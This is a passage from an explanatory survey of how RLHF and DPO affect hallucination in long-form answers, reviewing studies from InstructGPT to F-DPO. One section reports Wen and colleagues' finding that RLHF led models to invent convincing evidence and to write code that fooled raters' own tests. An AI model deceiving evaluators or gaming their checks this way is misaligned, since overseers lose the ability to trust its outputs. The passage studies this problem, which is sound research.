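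Tone had a similar effect in another experiment, where hidden instructions made the models write more assertively or more cautiously. The researchers checked 300 of the 1,500 resulting texts themselves. Crowdworkers found fewer factual errors than the researchers did, and the gap was largest for assertive texts. Crowdworkers also reported more factual errors in cautious texts than in ordinary ones, whereas the researchers found fewer, apparently because cautious texts were shorter and made fewer claims. The researchers accept that their own labels are not entirely unbiased, but the result is worrying for anyone who wants to train a model to express doubt.

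If raters reward assertiveness, training on their ratings should increase it. Assertiveness had a correlation of 0.68 with overall quality ratings. Llama 2 13B Chat, which Meta trained with RLHF, also sounded more assertive than other models with similar quality ratings. But the models differ in many other ways, and Hosking and colleagues call this preliminary evidence.

### Raters before and after RLHF

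A more direct test is to compare the same model before and after training. Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024) did this in *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*, using two tasks with known right answers. In the reading task, the model chose between two answers to a question about a long passage and argued for its choice. Thirty-five freelancers, most of them teachers, writers, editors or students, could consult the passage and had three minutes to decide which answer was right. In the programming task, ten students had ten minutes to judge whether a program was correct. They could write and run their own tests. The researchers drew 250 questions for each task, paid raters more for correct verdicts, and didn't tell them which version of the model they were judging.

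The researchers used PPO to train small models, with about seven billion parameters each, against three rewards. Two were reward models for the reading task, one trained on people's verdicts on similar arguments and the other on data from Chatbot Arena, a website where users compare answers from two models. For programming, the reward was 1 if the program passed two simple tests and 0 otherwise. This imitated the raters, who wrote an average of 2.4 simple tests per program in a pilot study. The correlation between this reward and the raters' verdicts was 0.59, close to the 0.63 between raters.

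Training barely increased the share of correct answers, but people approved of the answers more often. The rates at which raters accepted wrong answers, on questions that both versions of the model got wrong, rose sharply:

| Task and reward | Wrong answers accepted before RLHF | Wrong answers accepted after RLHF | Rise in overall approval |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reading, verdicts on similar arguments | 41.0% | 65.1% | 6.0 points |
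| Reading, Chatbot Arena preferences | 46.7% | 70.2% | 9.4 points |
| Programming, two simple tests | 29.6% | 47.9% | 14.3 points |

Both versions of the reading model invented evidence. Before training, this evidence was sometimes nonsensical, and the model might start by arguing for one answer and end by arguing for the other. After training, its arguments were more consistent and its invented evidence more convincing. One rater agreed with a wrong answer because of the "statement and statistics" the model had made up. The trained programming model wrote code that was hard to read but passed the raters' own tests. One such program passed 26.8% of the full set of tests, while the original model's attempt at the same problem passed 58.3% but often failed the first test a rater wrote.

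Wen and colleagues ruled out some less worrying explanations for the raters' mistakes. Raters spent as much time on the trained models' answers as on the original models' answers, and between 71% and 90% of them became less accurate, depending on the reward. When the researchers used actual correctness as the reward, the models gave more correct answers and misled people far less often. The problem therefore seems to be the reward rather than reinforcement learning itself. Hurried labelling can't be the whole explanation either, because the first reward model was based on judgements from people with no time limit.

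This is good evidence that the problem can occur in long-form factual writing, but it does not show how often. In the reading task, the model had to argue for one of two answers, which invites persuasion more than a request for a biography or a medical summary would. The reward in the programming task only imitated human ratings. The researchers did not count unsupported claims, and raters gave only an overall verdict on each answer. Wen and colleagues leave open whether raters who gave more detailed feedback would be harder to fool.

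High acceptance rates would undermine any penalty that relies on raters. If raters accept a share f of false claims, a claim that is certainly false earns

f − λ(1 − f)

points on average, where λ is again the penalty for a rejected claim. Stating it beats silence unless λ is greater than f/(1 − f). If raters accept 41% of false claims, a penalty of 0.7 is enough to discourage the model from making them. At 65%, the penalty has to be about 1.9. The rates for single claims in a long answer could be quite different from those for whole arguments, but a penalty that works at the start of training may be too weak by the end.

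### InstructGPT's two stages

The earliest prominent evidence on what preference training does to hallucination comes from InstructGPT. The comparison with GPT-3 on tasks with a supplied text mixed the effects of two training stages. OpenAI's *Aligning language models to follow instructions* (2022), the announcement of the model, separates them. OpenAI combined results across model sizes:

| | GPT-3 | After supervised fine-tuning | After RLHF |
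|---|---|---|---|
| Hallucination rate (lower is better) | 41.4% | 7.8% | 17.2% |
| TruthfulQA score (higher is better) | 0.224 | 0.206 | 0.413 |

Supervised fine-tuning on human-written answers removed about four-fifths of the hallucinations, and RLHF then more than doubled the remaining rate. In their paper, Ouyang and colleagues report a slightly higher final rate, 21%. On TruthfulQA, a set of questions that people and models often answer with common misconceptions, only the RLHF stage helped. RLHF seems to have made the model better at avoiding common misconceptions but worse at sticking to a supplied text.

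OpenAI told labellers to put helpfulness first, which may explain the rise in hallucination, but it did not test this. The comparison also doesn't show how many supported claims each version made. Labellers recorded whether an output contained a hallucination when they evaluated the models, but Ouyang and colleagues did not use these labels in the reward.

Supervised fine-tuning, like RLHF, can increase hallucination. InstructGPT's supervised stage did well on tasks where the prompt contained the necessary facts, but *A Closer Look at the Limitations of Instruction Tuning* (2024) reports that supervised fine-tuning increased hallucination because models borrowed details from their training examples. Expert evaluators traced 87% of 1,000 randomly chosen hallucinated phrases to the fine-tuning data. *Are Reasoning Models More Prone to Hallucination?* (2025) reports mixed results. Models with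 both supervised fine-tuning and reinforcement learning answered more short factual questions correctly than their base models. Most models with only reinforcement learning answered fewer correctly, and models with only supervised fine-tuning also did worse on average. However, accuracy is an imperfect measure of hallucination because it also falls when a model abstains.

### Marking the false passages

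Wu, Hu and colleagues (2023), in *Fine-Grained Human Feedback Gives Better Rewards for Language Model Training*, asked crowdworkers to mark errors in short explanatory answers that a small model, T5-large, wrote from supplied passages. Workers highlighted text that was irrelevant, repetitive, wrong or unsupported by the passages, and noted missing information. They seldom agreed on exactly where an error began and ended, but agreed reasonably well on which sentences contained a factual error. The researchers therefore rewarded factuality sentence by sentence.

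Each type of error has its own reward model. The factuality model takes the question, the passages and the answer as input, and gives each sentence in the answer +1 if it predicts no error and −1 if it predicts one. Training multiplies this score by 0.5. Suppose an answer falsely states that water takes longer to boil at high altitudes, then correctly explains that it boils at a lower temperature there. The first sentence loses 0.5 points and the second gains 0.5.

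The factuality reward has equal gains and losses, so it again favours any sentence with a better than even chance of passing. To limit padding, the relevance model subtracts 0.3 for each irrelevant phrase and adds 0.3 for each relevant one. This penalty is fairly weak, since a true but irrelevant sentence with only one phrase still earns a net 0.2 points. Without the relevance model, the average answer became about three-quarters longer, as the language model copied large parts of the passages.

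The same workers also ranked answers, so that Wu and colleagues could compare their method with ordinary RLHF. In answers to 200 test questions, workers then found the most factual errors from the supervised model, fewer after ordinary RLHF, and the fewest after training on marked passages. The new method didn't improve on ordinary RLHF by leaving information out. Workers judged its answers more complete in 19.5% of comparisons and less complete in 9.5%, with ties in the rest. The difference in overall quality was smaller: workers preferred the new method 30.5% of the time and ordinary RLHF 24.5%.

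In an ablation, the researchers removed one reward model at a time. Before reinforcement learning, the factuality model predicted that 73.5% of sentences were free of factual errors. Training with all three reward models raised this share to 82.5%. Training without the factuality model lowered it to 64.0%, so rewarding only relevance and completeness apparently made the answers less accurate. The 82.5% is a biased estimate because the policy was trained to satisfy the same model that produced it, but this bias doesn't affect the 64.0%.

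The method also encouraged copying. The factuality model agreed with workers on 77.8% of sentences, and its mistakes often involved sentences that paraphrased a passage rather than repeating it. Reducing the weight on relevance made answers longer and raised their predicted accuracy, because the answers drew more heavily on the passages. These results may not carry over to a model that writes from memory, because it has nothing reliable to copy.

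*Hallucination Mitigating for Medical Report Generation* (2026) describes detailed rewards that don't require human annotation. A labelling tool, CheXpert, compares each report with a reference report on 14 medical terms, and GPT-3.5 rates the coherence and plausibility of each sentence. The comparison penalises both missed and invented diagnoses. Plausibility is a much weaker criterion, because the false claims that fool human raters are also plausible.

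### Evidence for the rater

A rater who has to research every claim will be slow and will sometimes guess. *WebGPT* (Nakano, Hilton and colleagues, 2021) reduced this work by training GPT-3 to search the web and collect quotations for its answers. Raters compared pairs of answers, along with their references, for accuracy, coherence and usefulness. The researchers trained a reward model on about 16,000 comparisons. Raters also made more detailed annotations, but only their overall verdicts were used in training.

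The best version of WebGPT wrote 64 answers to each question and returned the one with the highest reward-model score. Labellers preferred its answers to those of human demonstrators 56% of the time. Other raters preferred them to the top-voted Reddit answers 69% of the time, although the researchers had removed the references for that comparison. Neither figure measures how many claims were false, and both could partly reflect style. On TruthfulQA, 75% of the answers were true but only 54% were both true and informative, so about a fifth were true but uninformative. A few of these were blank because of how the researchers shortened them.

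Menick, Trebacz and colleagues (2022), in *Teaching language models to support answers with verified quotes*, made support a separate part of the reward. Their system, DeepMind's GopherCite, backs each answer with a quotation from a web page and forces the quotation to match the page word for word. Raters compared pairs of answers. They judged whether each answer was a plausible reply and whether its quotation was enough to show that all of it was true, and they chose the answer they preferred. The team kept only raters whose preferences matched the team's on at least 85% of a test set. They trained the reward model on 33,242 rated pairs to predict both which answer raters preferred and whether an answer was supported and plausible.

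They tested the system on 115 short factual questions and 121 that called for an explanation. The shares of answers that raters found both supported and plausible were:

| | Short factual questions | Explanations |
|---|---|---|
| Supervised model, first answer | 50.4% | 36.4% |
| After reinforcement learning, first answer | 60.9% | 46.3% |
| Supervised model, best of 64 answers | 80.0% | 57.9% |
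| After reinforcement learning, best of several answers | 74.8% | 66.9% |

Reinforcement learning raised the share of good first answers by about ten points, though each figure had a margin of error of around seven points. Using the reward model to choose among many answers raised it more. On the short questions, combining the two methods did worse than selection alone, possibly because reinforcement learning had made the answers less varied and left fewer good alternatives. Replacing the 30% of answers that the reward model scored lowest with "I don't know" raised the share of good answers among the rest to above 90% for short questions and above 80% for explanations.

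GopherCite also shows that a model can meet the test for support without becoming more truthful. On TruthfulQA, raters found 59.3% of its answers supported and plausible, but only 22.2% truthful and informative, hardly better than the original model's 21.2%. Requiring quotations favours claims that someone has written down. Asked what drinking Red Bull gives you, GopherCite answered "wings" and quoted the company's slogan. Menick and colleagues point out that a true answer would have been hard to support, since few web pages deny that Red Bull makes people grow wings.

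Requiring exact quotations would have prevented the invented quotations in the experiments by Wen and colleagues, but not the selective ones. Genuine extracts that supported a wrong answer sometimes misled their raters, even when the whole passage was available. GopherCite's reward model receives only the chosen quotation, not the surrounding page, so it cannot directly penalise a quotation for being out of context.

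### Facts for the reward model

Developers can give reference facts to the reward model instead of the rater. *Aligning Large Multimodal Models with Factually Augmented RLHF* (2023) applies this to models that answer questions about images. Annotators compare two answers and judge which is more hallucinated, a narrower question than which they prefer. The reward model learns from these judgments and also receives captions of the image and the correct options for multiple-choice questions. A confident description of an object that isn't in the image should score badly because it conflicts with the caption.

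The paper reports less reward hacking and a 60% improvement over other models on MMHal-Bench, a test that penalises hallucinations about images. The 60% is for the whole method, so it does not show how much the extra facts contributed. The approach is harder to apply to text because no short reference covers everything that a long answer about a disease might correctly mention, whereas a few captions can cover most of what matters in a picture. The reward model would need to retrieve documents for each answer, and would have much the same problems as an automatic fact-checker.

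### Corrections as preference pairs

An expert who corrects a draft also supplies a preference pair, in which the corrected text is preferred to the draft. In the audit of emergency discharge notes, a developer could take each note from which a physician removed the invented splint, pair it with its draft, and use the pairs for DPO. The two texts are identical up to the first correction, so the probabilities of that part cancel out in the loss, and only the correction and the text after it contribute to the difference. Two separately written notes would differ in style, length and many facts, which would make it harder to isolate the error in training.

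Corrections may also teach the model to leave things out. Deleting a doubtful claim is quicker than finding the right one, so the corrected text is usually shorter. If the expert overlooks an error, as one physician in the audit did, it stays in both texts and training doesn't penalise it.

Because clinicians' time is scarce, some researchers imitate or automate this feedback. SYNFAC-EDIT, which *Hallucination Detection-Guided Preference Optimization for Clinical Summarization* (2026) cites, uses synthetic imitations of experts' edits. *Coverage-Controlled Preference Mining from Noisy Claim Verification for Evidence-Grounded Generation* (2026) describes pairs of clinical summaries that have similar coverage but that automatic checks rate very differently for support. DPO on these pairs reduced unsupported content without reducing the number of claims scored, so matching for coverage seems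 to avoid the bias towards deletion. Human experts had a smaller role here, with domain researchers assessing the summaries without knowing which model had written them. Their verdicts agreed in direction with the automatic scores.

Experts can also compare texts on one specific problem rather than on overall quality. For *AgenticSum* (2026), a system that revises clinical summaries, raters said which of two summaries contained more content that the source note did not support, and rated the severity of the problem from 1 to 5. The paper uses these answers for evaluation, but they have the same form as preference data and could train a reward model. Physicians can instead review the rules an automatic system uses to score answers, as they did for the medical model Baichuan-M3. This should take less of their time than marking each answer.

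### An AI critic beside the rater

A language model can help raters by listing possible errors in an answer. Raters check the list and give a verdict, which trains the reward model as usual. A person still makes the judgement, unlike in training on an LLM judge's preferences. In related proposals, one model argues against another or generates tests for a program. Menick and colleagues suggest that an opposing model could look for evidence against a claim, which would help expose selective quotation.

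It is unclear how well this works on subtle, misleading errors, which matter most. Wen and colleagues note that most studies of such assistance have not tested it on them. They tested a different kind of detector, a probe that looks for signs of deception in a model's internal activity. The probe had worked almost perfectly on a model that researchers had deliberately trained to write flawed programs, but it did little better than chance on programs from a model trained with ordinary RLHF. A critic that finds planted errors could similarly miss errors that arise from ordinary RLHF.

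AI critics also make mistakes. If a critic was trained on data similar to the policy's, it may make the same errors as the policy and leave the rater more confident in a false claim. If it reports faults that don't exist, raters who trust it will reject true claims, and a heavy penalty will then train the policy to leave out correct information. A trial of a critic should therefore measure how many true claims are wrongly rejected as well as how many errors are caught.

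### Cost, disagreement and missing knowledge

Wu and colleagues argue that detailed feedback costs no more than ranking, because each task took about six minutes per question and earned the worker $1.65. In that time a worker could rank four answers or mark the errors in one, so marking cost about four times as much per answer. Marking errors still led to better results, which suggests that a few detailed labels are more useful to developers than many vague ones.

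Checking is more expensive when raters have to find the relevant passages themselves. InstructGPT's reward model used 33,000 prompts with four to nine answers each. Min and colleagues paid $4 per biography, and at that price checking every answer would cost about $0.5 million to $1.2 million. A large developer can afford this, but the labels go out of date as the policy changes and its errors become harder to spot. GopherCite's developers therefore repeated the cycle of rating and training, four times for short questions and twice more for explanations. Each round would cost far more with physicians or lawyers as raters.

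Expertise doesn't guarantee agreement. InstructGPT's labellers agreed with each other on 72.6% of comparisons, and Ouyang and colleagues cite 73% for researchers in an earlier summarisation project. Asking narrower questions seems to help more than expertise. A reward model that Wu and colleagues trained on overall preferences correctly predicted only 57.2% of workers' choices, not much better than the 50% expected by chance, while their model for missing information got 70.9% of its comparisons right.

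Hosking and colleagues suggest using a pool of trained and well-paid raters, or combining the verdicts of several people. Training and pay can't fully solve the problem, because the raters in Wen and colleagues' study still made errors after practising the task and being paid more for correct verdicts. Screening raters for agreement with the researchers, as GopherCite's developers did, removes careless people but also favours those who share the researchers' blind spots.

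Taking a majority vote helps only if most raters catch the error. Suppose three people judge a wrong answer independently. If each has a 41% chance of accepting it, the majority accepts it 37% of the time, a small improvement. If each has a 65% chance, the majority accepts it 72% of the time, which is worse than relying on one person. A developer could instead reject any answer to which at least one rater objects. With the 65% raters, the wrong answer would then be accepted only about 28% of the time, but if each rater accepts 80% of correct answers, only 51% of those would be accepted. In practice, the same persuasive passage is likely to mislead several people, so extra raters would help less than these figures suggest.

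Giving raters evidence is a more promising remedy, because they then need less time and less knowledge to do the task. But they still can't settle claims that the evidence doesn't address. *VeriFact* (2025), which describes an automatic system for checking clinical text against a patient's records, notes that a statement missing from the records may be a hallucination or new information that the clinician wants to add. The clinician who examined the patient can often tell which it is, whereas a hired specialist with the same records can't. This makes corrections from the people who use the text especially valuable.

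## Experiments with preference pairs ranked by factual accuracy

An automatic checker can rank answers for factual accuracy, which makes it practical to produce preference pairs for thousands of questions. Since 2023 researchers have used DPO on such pairs to train models that write biographies, medical answers, news summaries and radiology reports. The share of supported claims usually rose, though in some experiments the models' answers lost a good deal of detail.

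### From several answers to a pair

The model generates several answers to each factual question, with enough randomness that they differ. A checker scores each answer, usually by its factual precision. Each preference pair then consists of a higher-scoring answer and a lower-scoring one.

Researchers differ in which answers they pair. Tian and colleagues sampled ten biographies of each person and paired each with every other, leaving out ties. Ten answers make 45 pairs, so their 296 training subjects yielded up to 13,320. Other teams pair only the best answer with the worst, because a wide gap in scores is less likely to be the checker's mistake. Extra pairs don't necessarily help. *FLAME* (Lin, Gao and colleagues, 2024) tested using every pair with a clear gap instead of only the best and worst answers, which gave about 50% more pairs but almost exactly the same factual precision.

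These experiments can show whether training on a particular set of preference pairs changes a model. They compare the trained model's answers to new questions with those of its starting version and, in the better studies, those of a copy trained on ordinary preference pairs. All of these models share the same original training, so a difference in precision is good evidence about the effect of the pairs.

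### Why the two answers should be about the same length

Taking false statements out of an answer makes it shorter. More accurate answers therefore tend to be the shorter ones in their pairs, and Chen and colleagues warn in *Learning to Reason for Factuality* that DPO picks up on this and produces much shorter answers. The formula shows how it can happen. The log-probability of an answer is a sum over its tokens, so the quantity that DPO compares is also a sum:

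β log (π(y|x) / π₀(y|x)) = β Σₜ log (π(yₜ | x, earlier tokens) / π₀(yₜ | x, earlier tokens))

Suppose training makes the model slightly more likely to stop at every point, which lowers the log-probability of each token before the end by 0.01. The log-probability of a preferred answer of 200 tokens falls by 2, and that of a rejected answer of 300 tokens falls by 3. The difference shifts by 1 in favour of the preferred answer, so the loss falls even though the model has not become more factually accurate. If both answers had 200 tokens, the two changes would cancel.

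For each prompt, Chen and colleagues chose the pair of answers with the largest gap in precision, provided the gap was above 0.1 and the lengths differed by no more than 10%. They sampled ten answers to each of about 4,000 prompts and still had 3,700 pairs, so the rule excluded little data.

Answers matched for length can still differ in detail. A 200-word answer can contain thirty specific facts, or ten facts and a lot of qualification, and the second kind will often have higher precision. Matching answers on the number of supported claims as well as length would be a stricter control.

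Developers can instead correct for length in the loss. Park and Ermon (2024), in *Disentangling Length from Quality in Direct Preference Optimization*, were the first to study how DPO exploits length, and added a regularisation term to prevent it. They studied ordinary preference data, where the preferred answer tends to be longer and the model becomes verbose. Pairs with a shorter preferred answer may do more harm. *Eliminating Biased Length Reliance of Direct Preference Optimization via Down-Sampled KL Divergence* (2024) reports that training on such pairs alone made the model's performance collapse. In *Style-Debiased DPO* (2026), a study of updating what a model knows, the preferred answers were short and the rejected ones long. After plain DPO, the model's answers averaged 15 words, compared with 28 without DPO, and left out the reasoning that the prompt asked for.

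Corrections to the loss can also overcorrect. The method proposed in *Style-Debiased DPO* raised the average answer length to 200 words at its best point and 382 by the end of training, partly because some answers repeated one sentence until they reached the length limit. *BA-DPO* (2026) tested an existing correction that removed 77% to 89% of the extra length caused by DPO, but left the model favouring the shorter answer. Matching the pairs by length avoids the need to tune a correction, as long as the model writes enough answers to choose from.

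### Wikipedia or the model's own confidence

Most of the later work builds on an experiment by Tian and colleagues. They used the seven-billion-parameter versions of Meta's Llama 1 and Llama 2 and compared two ways of scoring answers. One of them, FActScore, checks each claim against Wikipedia.

The other method needs no reference text. GPT-3.5 turns each claim into a question ("What instrument does Yo-Yo Ma play?"), and Llama 1 answers it 20 times. The claim's score is the share of answers that match the most common one. This relies on the idea that language models tend to answer more consistently when they are correct, which later work on self-evaluation develops further. As described, though, the score doesn't depend on whether the biography gave the same answer. If a biography calls Yo-Yo Ma a flautist and 19 of the 20 answers are "cello", the false claim still scores 0.95.

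The test covered 59 people and 50 medical conditions that were not in the training data. The table gives the average number of supported and unsupported claims per answer, as measured by FActScore. "Before DPO" means after supervised fine-tuning.

| Model and task | Before DPO | Pairs ranked with Wikipedia | Pairs ranked by confidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 1, biographies | 13.8 and 12.2 | 14.8 and 3.8 | 10.6 and 2.9 |
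| Llama 2, biographies | 12.2 and 5.2 | 17.1 and 2.0 | 11.3 and 2.1 |
| Llama 1, medical questions | 10.8 and 6.3 | 10.9 and 4.5 | 12.3 and 6.9 |
| Llama 2, medical questions | 11.8 and 6.8 | 12.5 and 3.5 | 11.4 and 4.8 |

With the Wikipedia ranking, unsupported claims fell in all four comparisons and supported claims rose at least slightly, so the models were not just saying less. The published recipe has no length filter, but this may not have mattered because all the sampled answers were single short paragraphs. The confidence ranking was less reliable. With it, both models made fewer supported claims in biographies, and Llama 1 made slightly more errors on medical questions.

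DPO can make a model state more true facts without teaching it new ones, probably because the original model's answers vary between attempts. If the model names the right birthplace in 60% of its attempts and various wrong ones in the rest, its preference pairs will mostly favour the right one, and DPO can make that answer more common. This kind of training helps only where the model already produces the correct fact fairly often.

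Tian and colleagues used FActScore both to rank the training pairs and to measure the result, so they also paid people to check answers from Llama 1 against the relevant Wikipedia articles. For biographies, the human checks showed precision rising from 58% to 85%, about the same gain as FActScore showed. For medical questions, they showed a rise from 66% to 84%, while FActScore went from 53% to 81%. The human checks therefore confirmed the improvement, but FActScore overstated it by about half on the medical questions.

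For Llama 2 Chat, which had already been through RLHF, training on the Wikipedia ranking cut unsupported claims from 6.4 to 4.1 in biographies but only from 5.5 to 5.3 in medical answers. GPT-4 judged most answers less conversational than before, and some biographies listed accurate facts out of chronological order. All the test subjects were well-known people or common conditions with their own Wikipedia pages, so the study provides little evidence about obscure subjects, where models hallucinate most.

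### Unfamiliar facts and long answers

Better-informed training examples can make a model less accurate. Lin and colleagues had Llama 2 7B write biographies, which had a factual precision of 39% when the model wrote from memory and 55% when it could consult retrieved documents. After fine-tuning on the biographies written with retrieved documents, the model's precision was 36%, compared with 38% after fine-tuning on those it wrote from memory.

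The effect was much larger with DPO. When Lin and colleagues ranked the model's own biographies with FActScore, precision rose to 42%. When they trained the model to prefer biographies written with documents over those written from memory, precision dropped to 24%, with almost 35 unsupported claims per biography. They attribute the drop to facts in the preferred biographies that the model did not know, which taught it to state things beyond its knowledge.

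A related explanation is that the model learned to imitate the look of well-informed text. In *MASK-DPO*, Gu, Zhang and colleagues (2025) repeated the experiment with a newer model, Llama 3.1 8B, giving it a reference document only when it wrote the preferred answers. The share of correct sentences fell from 49% to 39% and the number of sentences more than doubled, as if the model were writing from a document. Under either explanation, the model should write both answers from the same prompt and the same information.

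Lin and colleagues then tested general assistant training on the much larger Llama 2 70B. Their baseline used supervised fine-tuning on human-written answers, followed by DPO on pairs of answers that the model itself had ranked by how well they followed instructions. FLAME, their alternative, first separates instructions that call for facts, such as "Give me a brief history of coffee", from those that don't, such as a request for a story about a pig who goes to the moon. For factual instructions, supervised fine-tuning uses the model's own answers instead of human ones, and DPO adds pairs ranked by a claim checker. Lin and colleagues discard any of these pairs in which one answer follows the instruction much better than the other.

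The table shows the results for biographies. The last column is the share of comparisons on AlpacaEval, a general test, in which GPT-4 preferred the model to the baseline.

| Training | Supported claims | Unsupported claims | Factual precision | Preferred to baseline |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No fine-tuning, five examples in the prompt | 15.3 | 13.5 | 53.1% | not tested |
| Supervised fine-tuning on human answers | 21.1 | 26.8 | 44.7% | 27.1% |
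| The same, then DPO for instructions (baseline) | 24.6 | 35.0 | 42.3% | 50.0% |
| The same, then DPO for factuality only | 19.8 | 23.9 | 47.1% | 40.8% |
| FLAME, both stages | 25.9 | 28.5 | 47.9% | 51.2% |

Each stage of ordinary training added detail, but it added errors faster. DPO for instructions made biographies about 22% longer and answers on the general test 64% longer, which fits the view that a reward for helpfulness favours long answers. Optimising factuality alone removed many of these errors but produced a less useful assistant than ordinary DPO did. The resulting model's answers still won more often than those of the supervised model it started from (40.8% against 27.1%), so the training did not damage its existing skills.

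FLAME's biographies had on average 6.5 fewer unsupported claims than the baseline's and slightly more supported ones, so the improvement did not come from a general loss of detail. FLAME did give less detail about little-known people. For Marianne McAndrew, the baseline model produced a long biography full of mistakes and the FLAME model a shorter one, while both produced long biographies of the better-known actor Ji Sung. Even so, FLAME's biographies had about twice as many unsupported claims as those of the original model with five examples in its prompt, so FLAME reduced the harm that assistant training did to accuracy but did not eliminate it.

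When Lin and colleagues created factuality pairs for every kind of instruction instead of sorting the instructions first, precision was slightly higher but the model followed instructions less well. Sorting individual sentences in the same way made the results worse, probably because the classifier made too many mistakes.

### Learning only from the relevant sentences

Both answers in a pair usually mix true and false sentences. Suppose the preferred answer has eight correct sentences and two wrong ones, and the rejected answer has five of each. Plain DPO pushes up all ten sentences in the preferred answer, including the two errors, and pushes down all ten in the rejected answer, including the five that are correct. Mask-DPO, the method of Gu and colleagues, leaves those seven sentences out of the loss:

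loss = −log σ( β Σ log (π(s)/π₀(s)) over correct sentences s in y⁺ − β Σ log (π(s)/π₀(s)) over incorrect sentences s in y⁻ )

Here π(s) is the probability of sentence s given the prompt and the preceding sentences. *BALTO* (Li, Guo and colleagues, 2026) addresses the same problem in reinforcement learning by assigning credit to individual tokens.

Gu and colleagues trained Llama 3.1 8B on about 8,000 questions, using a specialised model, ANAH-v2, to label each sentence as correct or hallucinated. On 177 new questions about unfamiliar topics, the share of correct sentences rose from 49.2% to 68.4% with plain DPO and to 77.5% with masking. Most of the improvement therefore came from the preference pairs. Masking also increased the total number of correct sentences from 461 to 548, as intended, while plain DPO reduced it slightly, to 447.

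The researchers used ANAH-v2 both to label the training data and to score the test answers, so they also measured the answers with FActScore. Precision rose from 19.4% to 25.6%, a gain of six points compared with 28 under ANAH-v2, and the number of supported claims per answer stayed at about six. The two tools divide text differently and check it against different evidence, so their figures need not match, but a difference this large suggests that some of the 28-point gain came from the model fitting ANAH-v2's labelling.

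Biographies, which were not part of the training data, show a more familiar trade-off:

| Llama 3.1 8B, biographies | Supported claims | Unsupported claims | Factual precision |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 16.8 | 31.6 | 30.3% |
| The method of Tian and colleagues | 15.9 | 24.0 | 38.0% |
| Mask-DPO | 12.2 | 15.2 | 39.4% |

Mask-DPO made 43% fewer claims than the original model. Dropping claims at random would have removed about 7.3 supported ones, but Mask-DPO lost only 4.7, so it was somewhat selective. That loss was still over a quarter of the supported claims. The older method reached almost the same precision and kept nearly all the supported claims. Whether Mask-DPO is better here depends on how harmful the extra nine unsupported claims would be.

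A useful control would be to ask the untrained model for shorter biographies. *How Does Response Length Affect Long-Form Factuality* (2025) isolates the effect of length this way, asking GPT-4o for texts of about 100 to 500 words and keeping the rest of the prompt fixed. If the untrained Llama matched Mask-DPO's precision at the same length, a word limit would work as well as the training.

Mask-DPO also masks only whole sentences, many of which mix supported and unsupported claims. It treats a mixed sentence as wrong, so training lowers the probability of the true claims along with the false ones.

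For a fixed number of pairs, covering more topics helped more than asking more questions about each one. One question on each of 2,682 topics gave a score of 69.0%, while three questions on each of 894 topics gave 65.0%. Gu and colleagues suggest that training on one topic also corrects the model's knowledge of related topics. As evidence that training changed knowledge and not just style, they sampled up to 256 answers per question and kept the best. The original model reached 81.0% and the trained model 94.1%, so extra sampling did not close the gap. However, they also used ANAH-v2 to pick the best answers, so a lasting shift towards sentences that it accepts would produce a similar gap without any change in knowledge.

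### Correcting the labels of existing pairs

Developers already have large collections of preference pairs, and in some of them the preferred answer is the less accurate one. Chaduvula, Radwan and colleagues (2026), in *Reducing Hallucinations in LLMs via Factuality-Aware Preference Learning*, propose a way to reuse this data, which they call F-DPO. A language model, GPT-4o-mini, labels each answer as factual (0) or hallucinated (1). If the preferred answer is hallucinated and the rejected one is factual, the method swaps them. It then adds a margin to every pair that combines a factual answer with a hallucinated one:

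loss = −log σ( β (m − λΔh) )

Here m is how much training has raised the log-probability of the preferred answer relative to the rejected one, and Δh is 1 if only the rejected answer is hallucinated and 0 otherwise. In ordinary DPO, a pair's influence on training fades as m grows. With λ at 100, the value used in the main experiments, a pair with Δh = 1 keeps close to its maximum influence until m approaches 100. Reaching that point would mean multiplying the odds of the preferred answer over the rejected one by about e¹⁰⁰, so in practice the influence of these pairs never fades.

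The researchers trained seven models on 45,000 pairs. They define the hallucination rate as the share of whole answers that GPT-4o-mini scores below 5 out of 10 for factuality, which differs from the definition used in most work on long answers.

| Model | Before training | Ordinary DPO | F-DPO |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-14B | 0.072 | 0.080 | 0.008 |
| Qwen3-8B | 0.424 | 0.302 | 0.084 |
| Qwen2-7B | 0.182 | 0.238 | 0.082 |
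| Llama-3-8B | 0.258 | 0.290 | 0.154 |
| Llama-3.2-1B | 0.432 | 0.400 | 0.300 |
| Gemma-2-9B | 0.072 | 0.092 | 0.068 |
| Gemma-2-2B | 0.098 | 0.142 | 0.116 |

Ordinary DPO made five of the seven models worse, which supports the complaint that general preferences undervalue accuracy. F-DPO beat ordinary DPO on every model, although Gemma-2-2B still ended up slightly worse than before training. Most of the improvement came from the margin. For Qwen3-8B, swapping labels alone lowered the hallucination rate from 0.302 to 0.280, the margin alone lowered it to 0.150, and the two together lowered it to 0.084.

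The fall from 0.424 to 0.084 is less impressive than it looks because GPT-4o-mini both labelled the training data and judged the results, so the models may have learned to produce answers that it rates highly. Its judging prompt contained only the question and the answer, without evidence, so it could catch only errors that contradicted what it had learned in training. Chaduvula and colleagues found a correlation of 0.8 with human ratings on a sample of answers, but a judge can rank answers well and still miss the same errors as the training labels.

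The judge's factuality scores also reflect how harmful an answer seems. In one example, a user asked for a playful guide to settling a divorce without lawyers or authorities. The judge gave a compliant answer 1 out of 10 for factuality because it "promotes illegal and unethical behavior". In another, it gave 9 to an answer that refused to explain how to break a government agency's encryption. A model can therefore lower its hallucination rate on such prompts by becoming more cautious about harmful requests.

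Results on other questions were mixed. On AlpacaEval, Qwen3-8B's hallucination rate was 0.017 before training, and F-DPO raised it to 0.030. The low starting rate suggests that the earlier figure of 0.424 was due largely to the particular test questions. On the questions that produced that figure, the judge also found nearly half of the untrained model's answers inadequate overall. On TruthfulQA, F-DPO improved Qwen2.5-14B's accuracy on questions with a single correct option from 50.0% to 58.5%, but multiple-choice results are weak evidence about long answers. None of these measures counts supported claims, so they cannot show whether the models' answers remained as detailed after training. The strict labelling prompt gives some protection against lost detail, since it treats vague or incomplete answers as hallucinated.

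Some of the errors in the training data are artificial, because the researchers balanced the collection by having a language model rewrite correct answers with two or three subtle mistakes. The resulting pairs are alike in style and probably in length, which helps to isolate the error. But the trained model would not necessarily make the same mistakes, and if Qwen would never have written a false sentence, making that sentence less likely hardly changes what Qwen writes. A model could also learn to recognise the rewriter's habits instead of false claims. The judged answers were the models' own, so the improvement extended beyond the planted errors, but the experiment did not compare training with and without the artificial pairs, so it does not show how much they contributed.

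### When the source is supplied

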